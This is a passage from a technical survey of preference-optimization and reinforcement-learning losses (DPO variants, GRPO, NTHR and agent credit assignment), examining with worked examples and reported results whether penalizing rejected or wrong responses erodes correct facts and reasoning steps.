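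The edit also produces a response that contains C without B, which the original labels lacked. Developers could get such a response without an editor if a judge can check whole responses reliably. They could ask the model for several short biographies that mention Wollstonecraft's time in Paris but not her death, and have the judge accept or reject each one. If the judge accepts only responses without errors, an acceptance would show that C is correct.

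## Do corrections that treat the response as a whole work?

Masking needs a reliable marker, and token weights often need extra models or computation. Simpler corrections keep one label per response and change only the loss or the pairs. Some keep the chosen response's probability from falling, others weaken the penalty on the rejected response, and one swaps labels that conflict with the facts. Developers can also drop the rejected responses.

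Most of these corrections target likelihood displacement rather than the loss of correct facts. In the first Wollstonecraft pair, keeping the chosen sentence about *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* probable doesn't necessarily keep the true sentences about her birth year and *Frankenstein* probable, since they appear only in the rejected response.

### Holding up the chosen response

In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

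$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)-\mu\max(0,-\rho_\theta(y_w))]\big)\Big]$$

The number $\mu$ sets the strength of DPO-Positive's penalty. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the original setting as 5. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected response by 13. DPO's margin is then 10, so its loss falls. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 5 × 3 = 15 from that margin, leaving −5, so its loss rises.

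Also in 2024, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, divided by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 20 or 30 solutions to each training problem, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. After one round of training, the added term made a large difference on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and a smaller one on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

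| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, chosen solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, while DPO with the added term raised it. Further rounds with fresh solutions raised the three scores to 81.6%, 86.7% and 20.8%.

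Later tests on general chat data were less favorable. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate was 3.73% before preference training and 9.37% after DPO, but only 4.25% with the added term and 4.53% with DPO-Positive. Filtering pairs by CHES score also did worse than plain DPO.

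Cho and colleagues found smaller differences on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, both anchors scored about a point higher than DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the added term scored 0.8 points higher than DPO, while DPO-Positive scored 0.3 points lower. Each figure comes from a single run.

The source of the chosen responses may explain the disagreement. In the reasoning experiments, they were mostly the model's own solutions and had correct final answers. In UltraFeedback, they come from other models, and "chosen" only means better than the alternative. A chosen response can therefore be mediocre, and raising its probability can hold a model back. Pang, Yuan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their term is needed when the responses don't come from the model being trained.

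The strength of the added term matters too. Cho and colleagues warn that it can dominate training because DPO's multiplier shrinks while $\alpha$ stays constant. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, they calculate that it outweighs DPO's push on the chosen response at least tenfold, but they don't divide the term by response length. With that division, each token of a 100-token response gets 0.01 from the added term and 0.05 from DPO at the start. The added term becomes larger only when the margin passes about 22.

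In the biography pair, either anchor would help keep the sentence about *A Vindication* probable, but neither directly supports the birth year or *Frankenstein*.

### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, limits how much the loss can improve through the rejected response. It replaces that response's probability under the trained model with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model:

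$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\log(q\,e^{\rho_\theta(y_l)}+1-q)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the trained model's share of the mixture, and 0.5 worked best. Lowering the rejected response's probability, even to zero, adds at most $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, to the margin. Any further increase has to come from the chosen response.

The formula also gives the chosen response a floor. At the start, both log-ratios are zero and the bracket is zero. If the loss on a single pair never rises above its starting value, the bracket stays at zero or higher, so

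$$e^{\rho_\theta(y_w)} \ge q\,e^{\rho_\theta(y_l)}+1-q \ge 1-q$$

With $q = 0.5$, the chosen response therefore keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers only one pair at a time, so updates from other pairs could still push the probability lower.

For facts that appear only in the rejected response, the shrinking penalty matters more than this floor. DPO's multiplier for the rejected response gets an extra factor of

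$$\frac{q\,e^{\rho_\theta(y_l)}}{q\,e^{\rho_\theta(y_l)}+1-q}$$

This factor is 0.5 at the start and below 0.01 once the rejected response's log probability has fallen by 5. If that fall is spread evenly over a 40-token biography, each token keeps 88% of its former probability. If it all falls on "Paris", that token becomes about 150 times less likely. The shrinking factor reduces the total damage but doesn't direct the penalty toward the error. It also doesn't permanently protect the true sentences, because the loss for a single pair is still lowest when the rejected response has a probability of zero.

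In a stress test, Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 372 with DPO, 347 with the added likelihood term, 240 with DPO-Positive and 177 with Bounded-DPO. They then asked the models to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$. The model with the added term produced a long string of meaningless fractions, and the DPO-Positive model wrote that 12 − 3 is 8. The Bounded-DPO model reached the right answers, 3 and −3, despite a muddled step. This single example shows that a model can keep the chosen responses probable and still lose the ability to do simple arithmetic.

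In ordinary training, Bounded-DPO scored 29.95% on GSM8K, compared with 27.45% for DPO, and led DPO by one to two points on IFEval. GSM8K tests mathematics and IFEval tests instruction following, so these scores are weak evidence about stored facts.

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-f\,\rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

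This is the same as giving every rejected token a weight of $f$, as Dutulescu and colleagues did in their control run with uniform weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that a smaller $f$ helps the chosen response at the expense of the gap between the responses, as long as their gradients overlap in the usual way. The earlier example had gradients of length 3 and 5 with an inner product of 12. In the same units, the chosen response's log probability changes by $9-12f$ and the rejected one's by $12-25f$:

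| $f$ | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | −3 | −13 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −6.75 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | +3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

Values of $f$ close to 1 worked best in the experiments. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores answers in two-turn conversations, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. With Qwen 2-7B, no fixed value beat DPO, although some schedules that changed $f$ during training did. Values above 1 are risky, because Llama soon produced unreadable text at 1.05.

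With $f = 0.95$, DPO-Shift greatly reduced displacement. Its perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 22% and 5%. But its MT-Bench score was 6.44, slightly below DPO's. An AI judge preferred DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to 1, but one of the judge's instructions was to reward closeness to a reference answer from the dataset, which favors a method that keeps chosen responses probable.

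Other work also finds that reducing displacement doesn't reliably improve answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes SquaredPO, which consistently reduced displacement. Compared with DPO, it did slightly better on coding, worse on science and technical subjects, and about the same elsewhere. In models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) finds that DPO-Shift only partly prevents the chosen response's decline.

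### A floor under rejected tokens

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, start from a concern close to the one about erosion. They point out that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them can destroy useful patterns. Their loss has no reference model. Let $\ell_t$ be the log probability of token $t$, let $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ be the averages over the chosen and rejected responses, and let $\Delta = \bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l$. With their default settings, the loss on one pair is

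$$-0.1\,\bar\ell_w + \frac{0.1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t\in y_l}\big[\log(1+e^{-\ell_t-1.25})\big]^{2.5} + \max(0,\,1.5-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-2.5(\Delta-1)\big)$$

The first term anchors the chosen response. The second, the floor, raises the probability of rejected tokens when they become very unlikely. The third widens the gap between the two responses until a typical chosen token is about 4.5 times as likely as a typical rejected one.

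How much the floor protects a rejected token depends on the token's probability. When the responses start out equally likely, and leaving out the length factor common to both terms, the last term pushes each rejected token down with a strength of 1.19. The floor pushes it up with a strength of 0.02 if its probability is 0.6, 0.29 if it is 0.1, and 1.51 if it is 0.01. The two pushes balance at a probability of about 0.016. As the gap $\Delta$ widens, the downward push weakens, and the balance point rises to about 0.03 at $\Delta = 1$.

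The probability of Wollstonecraft's correct birth year could thus fall from 60% to a few percent before the floor stops it. By then, another year could easily be the model's most likely answer. The floor also applies to "Paris", so it limits the correction of that error as much as the loss of the birth year.

Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. It had higher MT-Bench scores than DPO on all three, including 6.15 against 5.15 on Gemma3-4B. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, SLIME scored higher than DPO on two models and lower on one. These gaps were between 0.8 and 1.4 points, and the reported uncertainty of each score was roughly 1 to 2 points.

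On Gemma3-4B, removing the anchor lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the floor lowered it only to 5.74. Changing the floor's exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the score about as much as removing the floor, to 5.76 and 5.66 respectively. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence for the floor, and none of the tests measured whether the floor preserved facts.

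### Correcting the labels

Raters sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers an answer that confidently names Sydney as Australia's capital to one that just says "Canberra". DPO would then penalize the correct answer.

Their method, F-DPO, gives each response a label $h$, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it isn't. If the chosen response has a 1 and the rejected one a 0, F-DPO swaps them. It then trains with

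$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w)-\rho_\theta(y_l)-\tau(h_l-h_w)]\big)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is usually 100. A pair with a factual chosen response and a non-factual rejected one must therefore reach a much larger gap before its loss becomes small. All other pairs get ordinary DPO.

GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, with instructions to give a 1 to any response that contained an error or unsupported claim or left out a critical fact. This rule is close to the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels can't capture partly correct answers.

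Swapping can create a pair that penalizes true statements. Suppose a rater prefers the four-sentence biography of Wollstonecraft, with its error about Paris, to the single correct sentence about *A Vindication*. F-DPO would swap them, unless the judge also faulted the short version for leaving out critical facts. The biography would then be the rejected response, as in the original example, and training would penalize its true statements along with the error.

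The training data also included synthetic errors, made by asking a model to insert two or three mistakes into a correct answer. These rewrites can keep much of the correct text. If the correct original is the chosen response, most of the penalty on that text cancels, much as it does with Jiang and colleagues' edited responses.

F-DPO reduced errors on held-out questions from the same source. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality:

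| Training | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 25.8% | 42.4% |
| DPO | 8.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| DPO with swapped labels | 3.6% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| F-DPO without swapping | 3.2% | 23.4% | 15.0% |
| F-DPO | 0.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |

The same judge labeled the training data and scored the results, so part of the improvement may be specific to that judge. On AlpacaEval prompts, the differences were much smaller, and Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, provided better outside evidence. Qwen2.5-14B picked the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

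These results show that whole-response labels can make a model more truthful. But the judge scored an answer's accuracy rather than the number of correct facts in it, so the results don't show that the model retained the true statements in its rejected responses.

### One biography under each loss

Suppose again that the chosen biography's log probability has fallen by 3 and the rejected one's by 13. Let the chosen biography have 10 tokens and $\beta$ be 0.1. The table gives the number that multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability at that moment:

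| Loss | Upward push on chosen tokens | Downward push on rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| DPO with the added term, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.127 | 0.027 |
| DPO-Positive, $\mu = 5$ | 0.373 | 0.062 |
| Bounded-DPO, $q = 0.5$ | 0.056 | Almost 0 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| F-DPO, $\tau = 100$ | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The push in the last column applies to the birth year, *Frankenstein* and "Paris". DPO-Positive more than doubles it until the chosen response recovers its original probability, because its penalty shrinks the margin and so keeps the multiplier high. The added likelihood term affects the push only indirectly. It raises the chosen response's probability, which makes the margin grow faster, so the push on the rejected response fades sooner.

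DPO-Shift gives true sentences in a rejected response almost no protection at the settings that worked best. Its weight reduces the downward push on the response by 5%, but the smaller margin raises the multiplier by about as much. F-DPO nearly quadruples the push and makes it last much longer. At a margin of 100, its multiplier is still 0.05, the value at which plain DPO starts. This stronger push is useful if the whole rejected response is wrong, but risky if most of it is true.

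### Training on chosen responses only

Training without rejected responses doesn't penalize the birth year or *Frankenstein*, but it also doesn't directly correct "She died in Paris". Pang, Yuan and colleagues found that supervised training on chosen solutions raised the probability of rejected solutions almost as much, presumably because the two had so much in common. This may explain why supervised training did worse than DPO with the added term on all three of their tests. It still beat plain DPO on two, GSM8K and MATH.

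The harm was greater on chat data. When Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on only the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%. They suggest that these responses are useful for comparisons but not good enough to imitate.

A model can also become less truthful when trained without the penalty. In Chaduvula and colleagues' TruthfulQA test, supervised training lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 37.1%, and to 39.3% when the training answers were all factually correct. So a fall in accuracy after preference training doesn't prove that penalizing rejected responses caused it.

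Pang, Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called MixDPO. It uses DPO on pairs whose quality scores clearly differ, then trains only on the chosen response in pairs whose scores are close. The second step covered 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In a close pair, the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, so dropping it may remove penalties that mostly fall on sound content. MixDPO's win rate was 14.42%, compared with 9.37% for DPO.

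They also ran tests that come closer to measuring lost knowledge:

| Training | MMLU, Llama-3-8B | MMLU, Mistral-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 63.78% | 59.77% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 63.37% | 57.57% | 30.5% |
| MixDPO | 63.20% | 59.73% | 38.5% |

For Mistral, DPO lowered both scores, while MixDPO kept them near their original level. This fits the idea that dropping some rejected responses reduces erosion, but the Llama scores show no such benefit. The DPO models also came from another project with its own training settings, so something other than the rejected responses could explain the difference.

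Even MMLU is an indirect test, because most of its questions probably have nothing to do with the rejected responses. None of the experiments on these corrections tracked true statements that appeared only in rejected responses. Bounded-DPO would be the most informative correction to test this way, because its formula implies that it should erode such statements the least and also do the least to correct the errors beside them.

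## Does the same happen when models are trained on right and wrong answers?

For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers often use reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. A wrong answer is again penalized as a whole, though most of its steps may be sound. The findings on this seem to conflict. Some researchers found that penalizing wrong answers holds back the likelihood of right ones, while others improved a model by penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones.

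### A group of eight answers

DeepSeek's researchers introduced a widely used method of this kind, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Training raises a token's log probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if it is negative.

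Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token gets +1.73 in a right answer and −0.58 in a wrong one. If a correct step has the same wording and follows the same text wherever it appears, these pushes simply add up:

| Where the correct step appears | Right answers with it | Wrong answers with it | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
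| In all eight answers | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| In both right answers and half the wrong ones | 2 | 3 | +1.73 |
| In one right answer and most wrong ones | 1 | 5 | −1.15 |
| Only in wrong answers | 0 | 3 | −1.73 |

A correct first step that all eight answers share gets no net push. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that, in general, a shared opening is in effect rewarded with the average reward of the answers that begin with it. Training reinforces the opening only if those answers succeed more often than the group as a whole. Training can penalize even the opening of a right answer, as the third row shows. Sullivan and Koller also found that answers often share openings in real training on mathematics problems.

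The cancellation is exact only if the loss weights all tokens equally, as the proof assumes. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so each token in a longer answer counts less. If the six wrong answers were twice as long as the right ones, training would make the shared first step more likely.

The step in the last row is like the true claim about Wollstonecraft's life in Paris, which appeared only in rejected biographies. Within this group, the step fails the gamma condition. But the model generates new answers the next time the problem comes up in training, and the step may then appear in a right one. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so GRPO doesn't penalize sound steps on problems the model never solves. The penalty is heaviest, at −2.65 per token, when only one of the eight answers is wrong. That answer may well be nearly correct,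 though the seven right ones probably share many of its sound steps.

### Right answers that barely gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether penalizing wrong answers also affects right ones. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they restarted from the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured the change in the log probability of the right answers.

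Many right answers gained very little probability, and a significant share of those from a DeepSeek model lost some. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalty on wrong answers, right answers to many of the affected problems gained several times as much. But with one of the Qwen models, some gained less without the penalty, so the penalty isn't always harmful.

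The problems with the weakest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly correct. In one problem about where pairs of curves cross, the model correctly found two crossings for the first pair but missed the only crossing for the second, and answered 20 instead of 21. In another case, the model reached the correct answer, 770, several times but kept rechecking its work until it hit the length limit. The checker counted this as wrong, so GRPO would penalize the correct answer along with the steps that led to it.

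### Choosing which tokens to spare

To reduce the damage, Deng and colleagues developed the negative token hidden reward (NTHR). It gives token $k'$ of a wrong answer the score

$$s_{k'} = \sum_k \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_k, h_{k'}\rangle$$

where the sum covers every token $k$ of every right answer in the group, and $h$ is a hidden embedding, as in the CHES score. The coefficient $\alpha$ compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. Each error is a vector with a 1 at the actual token, minus the predicted probabilities.

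Suppose the model gives "odd" a probability of 0.6 and "even" 0.4 at similar points in a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer says "odd". If the wrong answer also says "odd", $\alpha$ is 0.32, and penalizing "odd" there makes it less likely in the right answer too. If the wrong answer says "even", $\alpha$ is −0.48, and penalizing "even" makes "odd" more likely in the right answer. The score is the inner product of the tokens' gradients in the model's last layer, summed over the right answers. This makes it similar to the gradient comparison in GAW-PO, and Dutulescu and colleagues describe NTHR as the closest earlier work in intent.

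NTHR reduces the penalty on tokens whose scores exceed a threshold. It calculates how strongly the average token of each right answer supports the right answers as a group, and bases the threshold on the lowest of these averages. It then multiplies the penalty on the selected tokens by $2\,|0.5-p|$, where $p$ is the share of right answers. In the group of eight, this halves the penalty from −0.58 to −0.29. If half the answers are right, the penalty on those tokens disappears.

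In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but later dropped 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. The high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which all came from correct steps.

In the test with a single update, sparing the selected tokens helped right answers on every problem, while sparing the same number of random tokens helped only modestly. After full training, NTHR also had higher average scores than plain GRPO on five mathematics tests:

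| Model and training problems | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

These gains are less certain than they look because the average counts two small tests, AIME with 30 problems and AMC with 40, as much as larger ones. One more correct AIME answer accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain in the third row. For the 3-billion-parameter model, solving five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem accounts for more than the whole gain, and its scores on two larger tests fell. The evidence that NTHR keeps right answers more probable is stronger than the evidence that it makes models more accurate.

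Removing the penalty lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 41.14 to 39.84. Weakening it on all tokens of wrong answers, instead of only selected ones, gave 40.00.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers compared these two copies with models trained using GRPO and using PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward an unfinished answer will receive.

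Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

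Penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. The pass@256 column is more relevant to whether the model lost abilities. If the penalty had destroyed sound reasoning, the trained model should fail on some problems that the original could solve within 256 attempts. On MATH, the two models had equal pass@256 scores. The trained model could still have lost some problems and gained others, but the equal scores rule out a large net loss. Training only on right answers lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, so rewarding right answers reduced the range of problems the model could solve more than penalizing wrong ones did.

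Qwen3-4B gave a similar result. The researchers switched off the mode that lets it reason at length before answering. Penalties alone then brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the mode on. Training on right answers only didn't improve its accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of penalties to their effect on individual tokens. Because of the softmax, penalties change high-probability tokens only slightly, so the model keeps its basic knowledge of language and mathematics. When a penalty lowers a wrong token's probability, the alternatives gain in proportion to their current probabilities, which helps if the model already favors good ones. Once the model stops getting a problem wrong, that problem produces no more penalties.

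The second point also describes how probability moved from *Frankenstein* to *Dracula* in the earlier example, so the effect depends on what the model already knows. The experiments used Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning. With penalties alone, performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. A version that gave right answers a tenth of the usual reward didn't have this problem. It matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH and reached 56.7% on AIME with 256 attempts.

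### How both results can be true

Deng and colleagues tracked the probability of particular right answers after one update, while Zhu and colleagues counted solved problems after full training. One right answer can become less likely while other right answers to the same problem become more likely. Both studies found that training without any penalty gave worse results on most measures.

Fresh samples explain much of why penalties alone can work. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the model chooses a sound step 60% of the time and a faulty step 40% of the time. Answers with the faulty step always fail, and answers with the sound step fail half the time because of later mistakes. If training penalizes only wrong answers, two effects act on the logit of the sound step:

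- 30% of all answers contain the sound step and fail. Each lowers its logit by 0.4, an average of −0.12.
- 40% of all answers contain the faulty step and fail. Each raises the sound step's logit by 0.6, an average of +0.24.

The sound step gains 0.12 on average, although training penalizes it half the times it appears and never rewards it. In general, a step with probability $p$ gets an average push of

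$$p\,(\bar w - w)$$

where $w$ is the failure rate of answers that contain the step and $\bar w$ is the failure rate of all answers that reach that point. Training on right answers only gives the same average push. The two differ in practice because each update uses a limited sample. Rewarding one right answer takes probability from every alternative, including other right ones, while penalizing one wrong answer gives probability back to them.

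When a model trains on fresh samples of its own answers, a token with a probability of 1% appears in only one answer in a hundred, so the penalty fades as the token becomes rare. DPO usually trains on fixed pairs, so it can keep penalizing tokens that the model has almost stopped producing.

The formula also shows when a sound step loses probability. If a correct but difficult method reaches the right answer 10% of the time and a flawed shortcut reaches it half the time, training favors the shortcut.

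Clipping in GRPO slows any damage, and DPO's loss has no comparable limit. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. At the usual setting, a wrong answer stops pushing a token's probability down once that probability has fallen 20% below what it was when the model wrote the answer. Lowering a token to about a tenth of its original probability would take ten such batches.

When answers can be checked, the labels are more reliable than most human preferences, although a checker can still reject a right answer in the wrong format. Each response is also labeled right or wrong on its own instead of by comparison with another response. This brings the data closer to the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning, under which we can infer that every part of a good bag (here, a right response) is good.

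Stored facts may not be protected in the same way. The steps in mathematical solutions recur across thousands of problems, so other right answers can offset a penalty on factoring or listing primes, but a fact such as Wollstonecraft's birth year is relevant to far fewer prompts. Long factual answers also seldom pass a strict check. If biographies have 20 claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, about 12% of them contain no errors. More than a third of groups of eight would then have no accepted biography and provide no training signal. In most of the other groups, a rarely mentioned fact could easily appear only in rejected biographies. Neither study tested whether models kept such facts.

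### Correct searches in wrong answers

A model that looks up facts can search well and still give a wrong answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. They counted the first search in a wrong answer as correct if it found the same documents as a search in a right answer. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of wrong answers began with a correct search.

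The probability of the first search nevertheless collapsed, and the model began to write random tokens. Training with plain GRPO failed within 300 steps on all four models the researchers tried. Cancellation evidently didn't protect these searches, even though similar ones appeared in right answers. Two searches can find the same documents with different words, and then the reward for one cancels the penalty on the other only as far as their gradients overlap. The researchers also blame the retrieved documents, which are unlike the model's own writing and make the text that follows them less probable. Improbable wrong answers produce larger gradients.

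Their remedy adds a loss whenever a search or other action in a right answer becomes less likely, and applies it only to the tokens that lost probability. Training no longer collapsed, and the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on seven question-answering tests rose to 48.0%, compared with 35.0% for the best GRPO model from before the collapse. Like DPO-Positive, this correction supports right answers but still penalizes the correct parts of wrong ones. The result shows that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse, but not how much of the fall comes from penalizing correct searches.

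### Long runs with many correct actions

The problem grows when AI agents work through long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit to single actions, cites a software-engineering setup whose runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One wrong action at turn 3 can make the whole run fail, and GRPO then penalizes dozens of correct later actions as much as the wrong one.

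*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, that completed two milestones before failing. GRPO gave every action an advantage of −2.50. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem in robots. If a robot grasps and carries an object but fails to put it in place, training also penalizes the successful grasp.

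One solution is to compare runs that pass through the same situation. *AgentOPSD* (2026) describes a method called GiGPO that does this by using states that recur across runs to calculate a separate advantage for each step. Like the gamma condition, this relies on the same material appearing in both successes and failures. GiGPO can still misjudge an action. In one successful ALFWorld run, it gave the highest advantage to an unnecessary detour.

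Other methods use a judge. In *DRACO* (2026), the judge scores each run against criteria drawn up for that run, and a separate rule converts its verdicts into an advantage for each step. Training doesn't check whether the task succeeded. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps that check and adds a credit for each turn. Its judge scores whether the turn made progress, made good use of earlier information and followed the task's requirements. In one example, an agent had to remove a song from every playlist but overlooked one of two playlists it had already seen. The deletion received +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, a total of −0.1.

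ProCAP subtracts the group's average credit from each turn's credit and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. With two successes in a group of eight, a failed run's advantage is −0.54 before this adjustment. Early in training, the smaller model's average credit on one benchmark was about 0.27. With that average, a turn that made progress in a failed run would get −0.54 + 0.23 = −0.31, and a turn that misused information would get −1.41. The useful turn would still lose probability, but much less than the harmful one. If all eight runs failed, the useful turn would get +0.23, whereas GRPO alone would give it zero.

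Zhong and colleagues compared ProCAP with GRPO and two other methods that assign credit by turn, averaging scores across three agent benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| G2PO (compares shared states) | 40.5 | 53.7 |
| TRIAGE (one label per turn from a judge) | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| ProCAP | 50.4 | 65.1 |

Three of the four results for G2PO and TRIAGE are below GRPO's, so assigning credit more finely helps only if it is accurate enough. ProCAP's judge agreed with reference labels from another AI about 74% of the time. ProCAP also penalizes bad turns in successful runs, so its lead doesn't isolate the benefit of sparing good turns in failed runs.

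Zhang proves that records of what an agent read, did and achieved may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. This can happen when something missing from the record, such as the hidden state of a website, influenced both the action and the outcome. A reliable test would restore the situation exactly as it was before the action and try alternatives from there, but many environments don't allow this.
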